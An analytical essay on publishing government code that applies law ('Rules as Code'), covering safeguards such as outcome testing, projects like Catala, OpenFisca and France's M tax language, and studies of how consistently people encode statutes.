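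### Gaming and the cost of compliance

People change their behaviour in response to measurements and predictions, as Hildebrandt notes, and a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. If a tax authority published the patterns that trigger an audit, tax evaders would avoid them.

Eligibility rules are different, because a claimant who turns down a shift to keep her income below 1,500 is obeying a limit that parliament published. The objection therefore supports an exception for detecting fraud and similar tasks, much like the one in the Australian MP Kate Chaney's proposal. The exception would need limits, because an agency could use it to hide a system that doesn't work. Michigan's automated system accused nearly 40,000 applicants for unemployment benefit of fraud, and 93% of the accusations were wrong, according to figures that Ho and colleagues cite. Independent inspectors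 could examine exempt code in confidence.

Compliance costs are a separate worry because small firms, unlike large vendors, cannot spread the cost of documenting and testing their code over many customers. In *Explainable AI (XAI) in Rules as Code (RaC)*, Mowbray, Chung and Greenleaf (2022) see a related danger that governments and big companies will end up owning the coded versions of the law. They help run AustLII, a free online library of Australasian law, and compare this danger to the period before the mid-1990s, when online legal information was a monopoly.

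They propose that governments publish coded legislation under licences that let anyone reuse and modify it, and keep it separate from the code that runs a particular service. A small firm or a legal aid centre could then build on the official version without encoding the statute again. This would help where the rule comes from legislation, but not where a small lender sets its own rule. Everyone who reused the official version would also inherit its mistakes.

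### What could replace code inspection

Opponents can point to several safeguards that do not depend on publishing code. Outcome testing compares a system's decisions, on test cases or a sample of past cases, with what the law requires. A duty to give reasons makes the agency explain each decision to the person it affects. Human review lets an official or a tribunal decide the case again. Continuous evaluation, which Ho and colleagues propose, measures the accuracy of the whole service, including its staff, before launch and regularly afterwards.

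| Safeguard | What it can find that code inspection misses | What code inspection can find that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome testing | Pay recorded in the wrong month; worse results for one group; errors by opaque models | A faulty branch that no test case reaches, such as the rule for uneven pay when every test uses steady pay |
| Reasons for each decision | A false fact that only the claimant would recognise | A condition that the notice leaves out |
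| Human review | A special circumstance that no rule anticipated | The same fault in the cases of people who never appealed |
| Continuous evaluation | Staff who ignore or misuse the software; accuracy that declines over time | The exact line that causes an error |

The IRS's experience with its telephone service shows that evaluation is practical. The IRS began answering tax questions by telephone in 1974, and the first audit, in 1978, found that about 87% of its answers were correct. Congress's auditors kept testing the service with better questions. The IRS disputed their methods and in 1988 set up its own programme of test calls, which the auditors found reliable a year later. The programme still runs, and in 2023 the IRS reported that 90.4% of its answers on tax law were correct. State unemployment offices have no comparable programme. Independent researchers had to make 2,000 calls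 to government offices in 2021 to find that fewer than 40% of calls to unemployment agencies reached a person.

Evaluation also allows a comparison with human officials, which reading code cannot provide. Ho and colleagues report that in 2023 US agencies handled nearly half of all food assistance denials improperly or without adequate notice. A program with a high error rate might still do better. But choosing what to test is difficult. Congress's auditors admitted that "no one knows what constitutes a representative set" of questions for the IRS, and anyone who writes test cases for a benefits program has the same problem.

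Ho and colleagues argue that US law already implies a duty to evaluate. Under the *Mathews* test, courts decide how much procedure a claimant is due partly by considering the risk that an agency will wrongly take a benefit away. An agency that has never measured its error rate cannot say what that risk is. Courts have not yet imposed a general duty to evaluate, and the Michigan litigation suggests why individual lawsuits are a poor substitute. In the federal case, the claimants could not sue as a group because their circumstances varied, which left four plaintiffs. Their case depended on the wording of the notices, and the officials they sued had immunity. In a separate case, a state court held that using untested automated decisions violated Michigan's constitution.

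Human review has the same limitation. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) finds that Australia has restored adequate ways for individuals to challenge automated decisions, but has neglected harm that affects people across a whole system. Reviewers may also approve whatever the computer recommends. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites research suggesting that they often lack the time, context or skills to do otherwise, and that some follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility.

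Stated reasons are only as reliable as the process that produces them. Someone with the code of the US disability program could see which lines of reasoning its official explanations leave out. Code also helps once a test has revealed a problem. Testers might find that too many people with uneven pay are refused, but they would need to see the month-by-month condition to know why and to work out who else it affects. Diver criticizes coded law but still thinks that reading the code matters. COHUBICOL's *Diver publishes ‘Interpreting the Rule(s) of Code’ in MIT Computational Law Report* describes an article in which he explores how critics might engage with the text of code as well as its effects.

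Another advantage of published code is that outsiders can test it without the agency's permission. Evaluation usually depends on the agency's cooperation, and the IRS began cooperating only because Congress was watching closely.

The two approaches differ most clearly over opaque models. Nevada agreed to pay Google $1 million for a generative AI tool that analyses transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings and helps officials decide the cases. State representatives said they had first run dozens of tests, and a committee was to check the system weekly during fine-tuning and quarterly after launch. Under the strictest code requirement, Nevada could not base a decision on the tool's output, however well it performed. Under the evaluation approach, the state could use the tool if rigorous tests showed that officials made fewer mistakes with it than without it, even if nobody could explain how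 it reached a particular answer.

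## What governments learned from writing law as code

A regulator can demand runnable code only if agencies can write it and update it as the law changes. Several governments have tried. Most built calculators that tell people what they might be entitled to, while another system makes the decision. These projects show that lawyers and programmers can encode quite complicated law. They are weaker evidence that an agency could decide all its cases with code that outsiders can run.

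### A statute in Prolog

In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues described translating a large part of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules. Under the Act's first section, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent was a citizen or was settled in the country. In Prolog this becomes a rule with one conclusion, that the person is a citizen, and a list of conditions. A condition can have its own rules, so the program checks whether a parent was "settled" by applying the Act's definition of the word. The program worked backwards from a question, asked the user for any missing facts, and could list the rules behind its answer. It was built for research and did not decide real applications.

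The Act also covers newborn babies found abandoned in the country. It presumes that such a baby was born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog can imitate this presumption because it treats any statement it cannot prove as false. With no evidence of a foreign birth, the program concludes that the baby is a citizen. If a foreign birth certificate turns up a year later, the program has to withdraw that conclusion, even though the earlier facts haven't changed. A new fact never cancels a conclusion in classical logic, but it routinely does in law because statutes are full of general rules with exceptions.

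### How code can represent an exception

Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, for example, lets people who sell their main home leave up to $250,000 of the profit out of their taxable income. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for certain married couples who file a joint return, and another gives the higher limit to some widows and widowers who sell within two years of their spouse's death. A third cancels the benefit for anyone who used it for a different sale in the previous two years.

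The statute gives the general rule first and the exceptions afterwards. Programmers usually do the reverse and test for the most specific case first, so an ordinary program rearranges the statute and a lawyer cannot easily compare the two. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, introduced a programming language that keeps the statute's order. In simplified form, the two limits look like this:

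```
definition cap equals $250,000

exception definition cap
  under condition couple_qualifies
  consequence equals $500,000
```

The word "exception" gives the second definition priority over the first. Without it, a qualifying couple would have two limits, and the program would stop with an error. An exception can have its own exceptions. In a Catala file, each piece of code directly follows the paragraph of law it encodes, so a reviewer can read them together.

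Catala treats every such definition as an expression of the form ⟨e<sub>1</sub>, …, e<sub>n</sub> | p : c⟩. Here c is the general result, p is the condition for it, and the e's are the exceptions. The program evaluates the exceptions first:

- If exactly one exception applies, its value is the answer.
- If two or more apply, the program reports a conflict.
- If none applies, the answer is c when p is true, and there is no answer when p is false.

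For a single seller, no exception applies. The general limit has no condition, so p is always true and the answer is $250,000. The conflict error helps an auditor because it means that either the programmer made a mistake or the law contradicts itself.

The language also requires its users to settle some questions that the statute leaves open. To qualify under Section 121, a seller must have owned and lived in the home for two of the previous five years. The 2021 version of Catala had no built-in "year", so the encoders had to express two years in days. They used 730 because a tax regulation fixes a year at 365 days for this purpose. The New South Wales grant for children aged "four and a half" would have raised a similar question, but there was no regulation to settle it.

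Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers to encode about 15% of Section 121, although that part contains the main exceptions and a lawyer on the project considered the section one of the hardest in the tax code. They estimate that a small team could encode the whole Internal Revenue Code in a few years. That seems optimistic, because they are extrapolating from eight hours' work on part of one section, and Congress would keep amending the law in the meantime.

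The researchers also tested whether lawyers could read the code. They reversed a comparison sign in the code for the start of Section 121 and showed it to eighteen French law students with no programming experience. After 15 minutes of questions and answers, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law said. Only two of the seven spotted the mistake. The researchers call this very encouraging, and it is fairly impressive for beginners reading foreign law. But the other five were ready to certify faulty code, so an auditor should run the code as well as read it.

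### Calculators that inform people

France has the longest record with public calculators. In 2014 a team at beta.gouv.fr, a government incubator for digital services, began work on Mes Aides, a benefits website that runs on OpenFisca. According to the Digital Government Hub (2022), the site showed visitors whether they qualified and an estimate of how much they would receive. A related simulator for young people, Aides Jeunes, covers more than 700 forms of help and directs 80,000 people a month to them, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation.

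These services are useful, and they encode a lot in covering 700 forms of help. But a visitor who gets a favourable estimate still has to apply, and the agency that pays the benefit makes its own decision. An error in the simulator might discourage someone from applying, which is serious, but it does not change how the agency's software processes the applications it receives.

Merigoux and colleagues encoded the whole French family benefits calculation in Catala. The calculation draws on 27 articles of the Social Security Code as well as executive orders, and it depends on the number and ages of the children, household income, custody arrangements and where the family lives. The program is about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law. The researchers checked it against another encoding of the same rules, the official online simulator. They compared the two on some test cases they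 had written and found no differences.

The simulator's website did not cover children in the care of social services, so they could not test that situation there. They instead read the OpenFisca code behind the site, which was public and only 365 lines long, and found a different problem. OpenFisca had left out a rule that exempts families with one child in France's overseas territories from an income limit. OpenFisca corrected the code after they reported the omission.

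This is a very clear case of published code helping an outsider correct an error. Comparing results had not revealed the missing rule, presumably because no test case was a better-off family with one child living overseas. Someone with only the website might never have thought to test such a family. The paper's abstract describes this as a bug in "the official implementation of the French benefits". That overstates the finding, because the faulty code belonged to a simulator, and the discovery doesn't show whether the system that pays families had the same error.

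New Zealand's experiments were smaller. The government team that found existing laws hard to encode in 2018 worked on two of them, one that gives people with low incomes a rebate on local property tax and one that sets holiday pay. Its main result was the advice to draft new rules with code in mind. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *OpenFisca* now lists the country's Department of Internal Affairs among the organisations running OpenFisca in production, along with several French ministries, the French parliament, the city of Barcelona and the government of New South Wales. It lists Vancouver, the Canadian federal government and the United Arab Emirates' finance ministry as being at the stage of prototypes or assessment. The information comes from the software's owners, and "in production" only means that a service is live, which could be a simulator, a tool for policy analysts or a system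 that decides cases.

### Australia's sandpit

In March 2024 GovCMS, the platform on which Australian government agencies run their websites, invited agencies to try Rules as Code in a "sandpit". Each project took a limited set of rules from first idea to demonstration, usually within two months (GovCMS, 2025). Over 18 months, 13 agencies produced 16 prototypes. A typical team wrote the rules in plain English, turned them into a sequence of questions for the user, and coded them in OpenFisca, as GovCMS's *Rules as Code (RaC)* explains. Some prototypes calculated entitlements and others checked eligibility or compliance.

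The sandpit ended in September 2025, and GovCMS's *Turning policy into logic* draws five lessons from it:

1. Decide at the start which rules are in scope, who will use the product and what would count as finished.
2. Look for the rules in every relevant legal instrument, and agree early on the meaning of terms such as "spouse", "ordinary hours" and "work week", which may differ between sources.
3. Make sure the agency's decision-makers understand the project and are willing to work in a new way.
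4. Involve policy experts, developers, designers and managers early.
5. Keep briefing notes, templates and technical documentation so that others can build on the work.

Four of these lessons would apply to almost any software project. The lesson about sources is more specific to law, and it supports the argument that encoding exposes gaps. A second version of the lessons, GovCMS's *Turning policy in to logic*, reports that translating policy into code often exposed ambiguities in the policy. It also advises agencies to start with a small piece of legislation that suits the method. That is sensible for a pilot, but it means the sandpit's record comes from rules that agencies picked partly because they were suitable. A regulator's requirement would also cover unsuitable rules. Neither version reports how often the prototypes gave wrong answers, or how much time or money they saved.

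GovCMS took longer than it expected to move from a prototype to a live service. Its event notice, *Rules as Code*, promised a production environment in the first quarter of 2026. The Drop Times' *GovCMS Makes Rules as Code Available in Production* (2026) reports that the release came on 27 August 2026. The first use is a checker that determines whether an agency may join the GovCMS platform. GovCMS describes the checker as "simple in scope" and has published its rules so that developers can inspect and reuse them. A mistake would inconvenience a government department rather than someone who needs money for rent.

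### The program that computes French income tax

A program that predates the Rules as Code movement gives much stronger evidence that complicated law can be maintained as code at scale. The French tax authority, the DGFiP, calculates the country's income tax with rules that its staff write in M, a language it designed in 1990. The authority has maintained this code for more than thirty years, revising it every year to keep up with the law. The rules for 2018 filled 92,000 lines. Unlike OpenFisca's estimates, the authority's calculations are legally binding.

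For a long time, however, outsiders could do little with the program. After many requests under France's freedom of information law, the authority published most of the M rules. It did not release another 35,000 lines of C code that run the rules several times to handle returns involving more than one tax year. People could therefore read most of the rules but could not use them to reproduce a tax bill.

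Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020), in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, set out to close that gap by writing Mlang, a new compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run) for the M language. It took them over a year just to work out what M programs mean. They first entered made-up households into the authority's public tax simulator and compared the answers with their own. After this earned them some credibility, the authority let them read the original compiler in its offices, provided they took nothing away.

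Someone with only the published rules could not have worked out some of what they found. If a taxpayer leaves a box on the form blank, M counts it as zero when adding it to another number, but multiplying by it gives a blank result. To round a positive number, the authority's program adds 0.50005 instead of the usual 0.5 and then drops the decimals, so an intermediate result of 99.49996 becomes 100 instead of 99. The sums involved are tiny, but an outsider whose reconstruction differs by one euro cannot tell whether the cause is rounding or a misreading of the law.

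The tax authority's lawyers write test cases by hand each year. Mlang gave the right answer on all 476 that the researchers could use. This is good evidence that it reproduces the official program, although the tests covered a limited range of households and many described situations that the current rules would reject. The researchers then generated about 30,000 new valid households by computer and kept 275 that made the program behave in different ways. These covered parts of the tax code that the official tests had missed and exposed a few bugs, all in Mlang.

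MLanguage's *The Mlang compiler* reports that by September 2022 Mlang passed the authority's private tests for incomes from 2018 to 2021. It also notes that passing these tests shows only that Mlang reproduces the authority's calculation. If the M rules misstate the tax code, Mlang will repeat the mistake.

Mlang was also meant for the tax authority's own use. The 2020 paper reports that the DGFiP had formally approved it to replace the old compiler, and predicts that it would process all French tax returns within a few years. The researchers' public copy of the code closed to changes in January 2026. The *Mlang* page on data.code.gouv.fr, a catalogue of French public software, lists a copy under the tax authority's own name. The authority appears to have taken over the project, but this doesn't show that Mlang now calculates people's tax bills. Either way, anyone with some technical skill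 can download it and calculate a made-up household's tax under the published rules.

### Keeping the code current

The tax authority maintains its 92,000 lines of code because it needs them to collect tax. An agency that published a separate coded version for the public would have to update both that version and its working software every time the law changed. *Rules As Code* describes a trial in New South Wales on an energy-saving scheme whose rules had filled a 120-page document and changed every year as new technology came to market. Two versions of rules like those could easily come to differ. It would be safer to apply a code requirement to the program that actually decides cases, as the tax authority's M rules do.

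Agencies' working practices make updates harder than necessary. Merigoux and colleagues interviewed lawyers and programmers at a large French administration. The lawyers write a functional specification in ordinary language, and the programmers encode it, often without consulting the statute. The specification is often ambiguous, so the programmers spend hours on the phone asking the lawyers what it means. The lawyers also write the test cases, but tight budgets limit the number and quality of the tests.

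French military pay shows how much harm this separation can do. The calculation involves 174 bonuses and supplements, and the state tried three times to modernise it with contractors who were cut off from the people who knew the rules. A military family might be paid three cents, while others learned years later that they owed the state enormous sums. The state eventually scrapped the system. Catala's designers do not expect lawyers to write code on their own. They would instead have a lawyer and a programmer write it together, with the lawyer reviewing each line as it is written. This should reduce misunderstandings, but it requires lawyers' time, which the budgets already lack.

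Better tools may reduce some of this work. *CUTECat* (2024) presents a program that runs Catala code, records the conditions it meets, and uses them to find facts that would send the code down a different path. It generated hundreds of thousands of distinct cases for real French and US laws in less than seven hours of computing time. For the woman with one month's income of 1,510, such a tool could find the facts that cause trouble without anyone having to think of them. A lawyer would still have to say what the law requires in each case, and no one could do that for hundreds of thousands of cases. The tool would therefore be most useful for finding crashes and conflicts, or for comparing an updated program with the previous version.

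Since 2018, Danish ministries drafting new bills have had to check them against seven principles for "digital-ready" legislation, which favor simple, unambiguous rules. This leaves programmers fewer hard choices, but it does not require authorities to publish their code.

Dutch organisations seem to have used formal versions of legal rules internally for quite some time but seldom share them, according to *The thing with Rules*, a paper on the Dutch government website regels.overheid.nl. There is no widely adopted open standard, and separate teams may produce slightly different versions of the same small piece of law. In March 2026 about 250 people attended a European congress on Rules as Code in the Netherlands. Lindqvist (2026), in *Rules as Code in practice*, reports that they discussed how governments across Europe are already using the approach. The congress's action plan calls for shared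 standards, joint experiments and more professional training (NL Digital Government, *Presentation of Rules as Code action plan*, 2026). French, Greek and Dutch teams also plan another European pilot, on common formats for publishing regulations. These plans are sensible, but it is too early for a general legal duty to use such formats because the field is still agreeing on them.

American practitioners want much the same things. In the Digital Benefits Network's *Cross-Sector Insights From the Rules as Code Community of Practice*, they describe trouble with complicated policies and ask for more training, an open standard and a shared library of code. A shared library would help most where states apply the same federal rules, but each state would still have to encode its own options.

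### Which programmes decide cases

Of the programmes described here, the French income tax and the Australian checker for agencies that want to join GovCMS are the two that clearly use public code to decide real cases. The tax program was used to decide cases long before outsiders could read its code. Mes Aides and Aides Jeunes inform people, the British Nationality Act program was research, and most of the Australian work was prototypes. Catala has got as far as two proofs of concept, one with the French family benefits fund and the other with the tax authority, according to Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026). Some Dutch organisations may well decide cases with formal rules, but those systems would not meet the code requirement if the organisations keep the rules private.

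The small number does not prove that the requirement is impractical, because few governments have tried to publish the code that decides cases. France's experience suggests that an agency that already automates a calculation has done most of the work needed to comply. It would still have to release the missing parts of its code, document its programming language and publish its test cases. The DGFiP keeps its tests private, so outsiders can check the program only against cases they make up or generate themselves.

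*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), a study of Korean rules on which firms count as small or medium-sized, reviews how earlier projects tested their encodings of law. None of those projects tested executable rules against independent records of real outcomes as the law changed from one version to the next. Mlang's developers used the tax authority's own tests, Catala's compared their answers with a simulator's, and the makers of two American calculators, Tax-Calculator and PolicyEngine, compared theirs with a third calculator's. Comparing two calculators will not reveal a misreading of the law built into both.

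## How consistently people translate law into code

When official code differs from an auditor's reading of a statute, the government has probably made a mistake if competent people who encode the same law usually produce the same rules. If they usually produce different rules, the difference may only be one of interpretation. A few small studies of people translating law into code found a great deal of disagreement, though some of it was only about names and some was plain error.

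### Three lawyers and the Copyright Act

Research Features' *Digital distortions arising when encoding regulation* describes a late-2020 experiment in which Alice Witt, Anna Huggins and colleagues asked three legally trained research assistants to encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act. The assistants wrote in Turnip, a language designed for legal rules. A Turnip coder first defines "atoms", statements that can be true or false, such as "is a person", and then combines them into if-then rules. The coder can also mark a conclusion as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition, and rank an exception above a general rule.

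In the first week, each assistant worked alone for up to seven and a half hours on four exceptions to copyright infringement. These allow "fair dealing" with a work for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and reporting the news. In the second week, they encoded provisions on what copyright is, which works have it and what infringes it. They first agreed on a file of key atoms in a two-hour online meeting. Each then coded alone again, and could consult the file but not change it. In both weeks they encoded only the words of the Act, not court decisions.

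A program then compared the text of each pair of coders' files. It divided the number of atoms the two files had in common by the average number of atoms per file. If one coder wrote 40 atoms, another wrote 60 and five were the same, their similarity would be 5/50, or 10%. Average similarity rose from 4.27% in the first week to 57.64% in the second.

Those figures cover only the coders' vocabulary. The researchers also measured whole rules in the same way, then tidied the code by hand and measured everything again. To tidy it, they standardised capitalisation in names, removed words such as "the" and "a", put verbs into the present tense and repaired rules that would not run.

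| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Tidying the code alone raised the first week's similarity of atoms from about 4% to nearly 40%, which means much of the original disagreement was over superficial differences such as spelling. But even with an agreed vocabulary and tidy code, the coders shared well under half of their rules.

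Two rules can look different and do the same thing. "If A or B, then C" can be one rule or two in Turnip, and the choice makes no difference to anyone the law affects. One provision gives copyright owners control over commercial rental but excludes computer programs. One assistant wrote it as a single rule containing a "not", another wrote three rules, with an exception that outranked the general one, and both versions were valid.

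Similar code can also be wrong. If all three assistants had misread a section the same way, they could have scored 100%, and a meeting can spread a mistake as easily as it corrects one. The researchers describe a case where agreement would have been risky. One assistant treated "research or study" as a single atom, while another split it into two. The researchers prefer the split because an Australian court had considered research and study separately. The difference may matter less than they suggest, because the exception covers both purposes, and anyone who answers the combined question correctly will get the same result.

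The experiment can't show how much the meeting helped. Three people who already worked together are too few to represent coders in general. Switching provisions in the second week kept them from becoming too familiar with the text, but the new provisions may have been easier to name consistently. The coders had also had a week's practice by then, and no comparison group encoded the new provisions without a meeting. People who share a list of terms will also naturally use more of the same terms.

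Running all three programs on the same facts and comparing their answers would be more useful to an auditor. The researchers did some preliminary testing against selected court cases but left rigorous testing for later.

### What the meeting could not settle

The researchers also recorded what made the Act hard to encode, and these difficulties tell an auditor more than the percentages do:

- **Vague terms.** The Act refers to "a device ordinarily used to store computer programs" without saying how common that use must be.
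- **Unclear structure.** The definition of copyright mentions adaptations of "the first-mentioned work", and a coder has to work backwards through the section to find out which work that is.
- **Open lists.** The matters a court must consider when deciding whether someone authorised an infringement "include" that person's power to prevent it. The court may consider other things too, so code that checks only the listed matters narrows the law.
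- **Links to other texts.** Definitions in section 10 affect almost every other section, and court decisions can give a word a meaning that the Act never mentions.
- **Facts that nobody can know in advance.** Whether a news report sufficiently acknowledged someone's work depends on the report.

The assistants also made at least one slip. The Act lists matters to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard when judging whether a use for research or study is fair. One of the three assistants encoded these matters as ordinary statements, which lost the obligation to consider them.

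A second reader could correct that slip, and careful reading will show which work is the "first-mentioned" one, but rereading won't establish what "ordinarily" means. For such terms, the assistants often put an asterisk in the atom's description and added a note that the user should consult court decisions. That was sensible, and close to what Jersey's drafters propose, but it leaves part of the decision to whoever reads the note.

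### Programmers who got a clear law wrong

The copyright researchers had no correct version to compare their coders' work against. Escher and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a law with one part that courts interpret in only one way. Between April and December 2021, they asked fifteen teams to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a website that would tell people whether the excerpt applied to them.

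The excerpt lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts from fraud, "domestic support" such as child support and alimony, and student debts, unless repaying a student debt would cause "undue hardship". Courts agree that they must consider each debt separately. Someone who owes both child support and a student loan must keep paying the child support but may still be able to cancel the loan.

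Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Only two of the fifteen websites gave correct and complete advice about the three types of debt. Several teams thought the law let fraudsters escape their debts by enrolling as students. Others thought that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy. Their websites stopped asking questions once a user reported child support, so a user who also had a student loan might never learn that relief was possible.

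The computer scientists mostly thought the task was simple and spent a median of seven minutes researching the law online. The law students spent about half an hour, and those who explained the law to their partners did so correctly. Problems usually began when the law students wrote the law down for the programmer. Their outlines and flowcharts often omitted what should happen to a person with several debts, so the programmer had to guess. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing the program.

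Both successful teams argued about the law or kept returning to it. One team was a pair of computer scientists, one of whom looked up guidance from a consumer law charity and talked the other out of a wrong reading. In the successful mixed team, the law student asked how the program's files worked and eventually wrote instructions that were close to code.

Escher and colleagues conclude that adding a legal expert did not lower the error rate. One in six teams with a legal expert succeeded, compared with one in nine of the others, but these numbers are too small to show whether lawyers help. The researchers also conclude that nobody can predict whether people will translate a particular law accurately, however clear it is. That goes somewhat further than their evidence. The participants were students and recent graduates who finished in about three hours on average, including a warm-up exercise,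 and did not have to write formal tests. The researchers say these conditions resemble a charity's project or a weekend coding event more than an established company's tax software. They found the errors by inventing debtors with several kinds of debt, which a competent agency could also do before launch.

The computer scientists' confidence is more worrying. Fifteen of the nineteen agreed that court clerks without legal training could use the tools and record the tools' output as the official outcome of cases, while none of the six law students did. A regulator should not take a programmer's assurance as evidence that code is correct.

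### Lawyers who made a vague law harsher

"Undue hardship" was a different problem because American courts disagree on what it means. Most federal appeals courts follow the *Brunner* standard, under which debtors must prove that they cannot maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying, that their situation is likely to last, and that they have made good-faith efforts to repay. Two are more lenient and weigh all the circumstances.

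None of the nine teams without a lawyer recognised that the phrase was ambiguous, although three had come across *Brunner* online and ignored it. Six teams asked users whether repayment would cause them undue hardship. Two copied a definition from disability law, even though it referred to employers. One left hardship out, so its website told people they could never cancel a student debt.

All six mixed teams recognised the ambiguity. Five made the test stricter than the one courts apply, and the sixth told users to consult a lawyer. Many of the law students replaced the "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above it. One team asked users whether they would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities". Judges have been more lenient, accepting that debtors may spend a little on recreation or a pet.

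The law students knew they were simplifying. They believed a computer needed sharp boundaries, and they chose the interpretations that seemed easiest to encode. This supports the worry, shared by Mireille Hildebrandt and other critics, that whatever fits in a program will replace judgement. It also suggests that involving lawyers won't solve this if they misunderstand what code can do, since any of these teams could have written a program that takes a person's judgement of hardship as an input.

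Five teams are too few to prove that encoding generally makes law harsher, and Escher and colleagues present this as a question for further research. But it would be worth checking for this effect in any benefits program, because people can easily mistake a stricter reading for a more precise one.

### Small choices in French housing benefit

The experiments involved small groups working for a few hours, whereas French housing benefit is a real system that pays about €18 billion a year to more than 5.5 million recipients, using six methods of calculation and four formulas. In the slides for their talk *Règles, calcul et politique*, Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022) explain why they could not use the official source code in their study, *Rules, Computation and Politics*. The family benefits fund, CNAF, used two systems. It had published the code of the older one, from about 1997, but the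 researchers found it unreadable. The newer one, from about 2018, used a proprietary language, and its code was not public. A regulator who required publication but not readability could end up with code like the older system's.

To rebuild the calculation from the law, the investigators collected 106 pages of legislation and regulations and wrote 7,000 lines of code. A lawyer and a programmer spent 50 hours coding together, as Catala's designers recommend, and legal research and other programming took another 120 hours. That is modest for a benefit of this size, and a charity or a parliamentary committee could probably pay for it. The investigators also interviewed ten ministry officials about how they write the rules, but CNAF's IT department hardly responded.

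The slides give three concrete cases of choices that programmers had made unnoticed. They do not assign the cases to the study's three types, but each seems to fit one:

- **Imprecision** is a loss of exactness between the law and the program. An application form asked for the date on which a child was conceived, probably because this made the calculation easier. Few parents know that date exactly, and it is also medical information.
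- **Simplification** reduces the number of situations that the program distinguishes. The form simplified the applicant's family situation in a way that could confuse people filling it in.
- **Invisibilization** hides a case or a choice from view. The investigators found a borderline case, involving two different kinds of housing benefit, that worked in the claimant's favour and that possibly nobody had noticed.

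These are minor compared with leaving out an exception, and one of them helps claimants. They matter because nobody with the authority to change the rules seems to have approved them. The ministries that supervise CNAF could not see its source code and lacked the expertise to inspect it. They set improvement targets for CNAF, but CNAF itself chose them.

The investigators also found mistakes in the law. One ministerial order gave an amount as €459 when it should have been €59.47, and another omitted a table of figures needed for the calculation. The government corrected both in July 2022 after the investigators reported them. Until then, a program that followed the law exactly would have used €459. Any sensible programmer would have used the right figure, but the code would then have differed from the published law. An auditor who found the difference would need to ask what the ministry had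 meant.

The interviews showed that the software also influences the law. State engineers, not lawyers, write the detailed regulations at the housing ministry, and if CNAF says it can't implement a rule, they rewrite it. The code and the law will then match, so an auditor who only compares them will find nothing wrong. The auditor would need to see the earlier draft and CNAF's objection to it to discover that a technical limit had changed the policy.

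### Code written for one purpose

Coders can also make different choices because they plan to use the code for different purposes. Huggins, Witt and Burdon studied this in *Digital distortions and interpretive choices* by encoding Australia's ePayments Code, a voluntary code of conduct for consumer payments such as cash-machine withdrawals. They use the term "digital distortions" for mismatches between a regulation and its coded version that arise from the coder's interpretive choices.

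They compare encoding to drawing a map, an idea that they take from the sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos. A mapmaker has to leave things out, and what to leave out depends on who will use the map. They apply four terms from mapmaking:

1. *Scale* is the choice of which rules, guidance and institutions to take into account.
2. *Projection* is the conflict between a computer's strict logic and the way people interpret regulations.
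3. *Symbolisation* is the effect of the coding language, which makes some features of a rule more prominent than others. Turnip, for example, has a symbol for an obligation, while a coder in most other languages would have to express "must" through the name of a variable.
4. *Orientation* covers the purpose of the code, the needs of its users and the values of the people who wrote it.

The researchers wanted to inform consumers, and according to Research Features their code was mainly effective for that. Anyone with another purpose would have to adapt it. A bank checking its own procedures, for instance, might need details that a customer wouldn't ask about.

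Two defensible encodings of the same law can each be unsuitable for the other's purpose, which is a problem for proposals to publish one official coded version of each law for everyone to use. Burdon (2024) draws a related distinction between computational, legal and regulatory approaches to interpreting the same instrument. An auditor should therefore ask what a program was built to do.

Huggins and her co-authors recommend that coders record their interpretive choices so that outsiders can review them. This seems right, and it would take little extra work if coders did it as they went along. But a record would not have revealed the choices that programmers made without realising it when they coded French housing benefit. To find those, someone else has to encode the law independently and compare the two versions.

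### Which disagreements need a legal decision

Better working methods can remove many of the disagreements in these studies. An agreed vocabulary resolves differences in naming. Test cases that combine several circumstances would have exposed the bankruptcy websites that failed to account for student loans, and a second reader could have caught the lost "shall". Independent encodings also help, as when Merigoux and colleagues found that OpenFisca was missing a rule for overseas families. In all these examples, once someone points out the mistake, people can confirm it from the statute or a settled reading of it.

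Other disagreements remain however careful the coders are. The statute does not specify how much hardship is "undue", just as the income rule in the earlier example does not specify whether to average. A program could narrow the question by asking where the debtor lives and presenting the standard that applies there, since most American judges must follow their local standard. But a judge would still have to decide whether a particular debtor met that standard.

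When the law leaves a choice open, coders should either make the program stop for a person's judgement or get a decision from someone entitled to make it. Parliament can amend the statute, and a department can issue a regulation if the statute gives it that power. A court can rule on the meaning, but often only after the program is in use. Australia's federal courts cannot advise coders in advance, because they may hear a matter only if someone's immediate right, duty or liability is at stake. In the meantime, the department has to adopt a provisional reading, which it should publish under the name of the official who approved it.

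It is hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from a translation error or from ambiguity in the law. Escher and colleagues point out that laws are not labelled as clear or unclear, and none of their teams without a lawyer noticed the ambiguity in "undue hardship". A reasonable procedure would be for two teams to encode a law separately, run both programs on the same cases and send every difference in the results to a lawyer. If the lawyer can cite a provision or judgment that settles the point, one of the programs contains a translation error. If not, the agency needs a legal decision.

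This procedure would miss any mistake that both teams made. Five of the six mixed teams made the hardship test too strict, so two of them could easily have agreed on a wrong answer. To catch shared mistakes, the agency would also need test cases from someone who knew how judges had treated real debtors.

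## How well language models translate law into code

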